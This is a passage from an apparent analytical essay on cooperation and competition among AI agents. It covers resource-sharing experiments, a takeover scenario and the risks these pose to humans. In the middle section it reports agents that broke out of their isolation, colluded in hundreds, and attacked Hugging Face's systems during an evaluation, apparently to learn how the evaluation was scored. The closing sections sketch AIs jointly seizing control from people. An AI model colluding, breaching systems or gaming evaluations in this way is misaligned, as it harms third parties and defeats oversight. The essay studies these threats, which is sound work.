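| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 35.5% | 57.6% |
| Calculated for selfish, patient users | 0 | 0 |
| Calculated for selfish, less patient users | 35.6% | 58.2% |

In the calculations, patient users value the next round's service at 95% of the present round's, and less patient users value it at 90%. Both are equally selfish, but the patient users switch off some appliances or contribute spare power because they will need the reserve later. The lack of an agreement was therefore not the only reason the models failed. More foresight could have saved the reserve, and future AIs may have more foresight.

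Foresight does less to encourage cooperation as groups grow. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for a game in which each player harvests either a normal or a double share of a stock. If everyone takes the normal share, the stock recovers fully. If one player takes double, the stock starts the next round 16% smaller in a group of four and less than 1% smaller in a group of 64. That player doubles its harvest in both cases, but bears much less of the damage in the larger group.

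The experimenters simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever had earned more. On a scale where 0 is the smallest possible total harvest and 100 is the largest, users in groups of four eventually scored 91, while those in groups of 64 scored 15. Only 19% of users in the groups of 64 still used strategies meant to benefit the group. This resembles the selection for selfish AIs in Hendrycks's argument, except that people choose which strategies to copy. The simulation did not allow agents to communicate, build reputations or punish anyone, all of which help people share resources.

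Even if strong agents cooperate to preserve a shared resource, a weaker agent might not survive. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a fishery for five agents that each need seven fish a round. In its harshest version, the lake can eventually hold only 56 fish, and the fish left after each round double, up to that limit. The agents can therefore take 28 fish a round indefinitely, which feeds only four of them. If four strong agents agreed to take seven each, they would preserve the stock, but the fifth, weaker agent would starve.

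### What happened when agents could communicate

Most of the groups that overused a resource in these experiments could not communicate. Agents that can communicate may cooperate on a large scale. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

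The incident shows that current agents can work together in large numbers on something their developer has not authorised. This is collusion in Hammond and colleagues' terms. It also weakens the hope that AIs will be too clumsy to act together, since hundreds did so without an outside leader.

But the agents came from one developer and were working on the same evaluation, so they had little reason to compete. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to find out how the evaluation was scored, which is very different from a plan against humanity. About 500 of them did not take part. The incident therefore supports Karnofsky's premise for AIs from a single company, but gives little evidence about whether the AIs of rival companies or hostile governments would trust one another.

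### The worst mixture for humans

The worst mix of cooperation and competition would probably be AIs that cooperated to take control away from people, kept peace and law among themselves, and then competed freely for land and energy. Suppose the herding families join forces once to take the foragers' weapons and fields, then each goes back to adding cattle. The foragers can no longer defend themselves, the families fight no wars that would keep their herds small, and nobody limits the grazing.

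Each part of this mixture would remove something that might otherwise save people. If AIs seized power together, people could no longer shut them down. A law that protected only AIs would remove the AIs' fear of being next, which Assadi relies on. Peace would let industry grow, and AIs that could repair one another would have less need for human help, which is what protects people in Lo and Zhao's model. Without agreed limits, rivals would take any farmland or clean air that an AI left for people.

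Full cooperation might be safer, though not reliably. If Christiano is right that sparing humanity would take very little of the AIs' resources, a slight preference for human survival might be enough for AIs that could limit their own industry to spare people. But if the AIs wanted people dead, full cooperation would let them share the work of finding the last survivors. With no cooperation at all, some AIs might protect people as allies, or the AIs' wars might ruin the planet.

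The evidence for this ranking is weak. The Hugging Face incident shows cooperation among one company's agents, and the experiments show other agents overusing resources they needed themselves. No experiment described here let strong agents bargain with one another while weaker agents depended on what the strong ones left. The fishery experiment could test this if four of the agents could communicate and take fish from the fifth.
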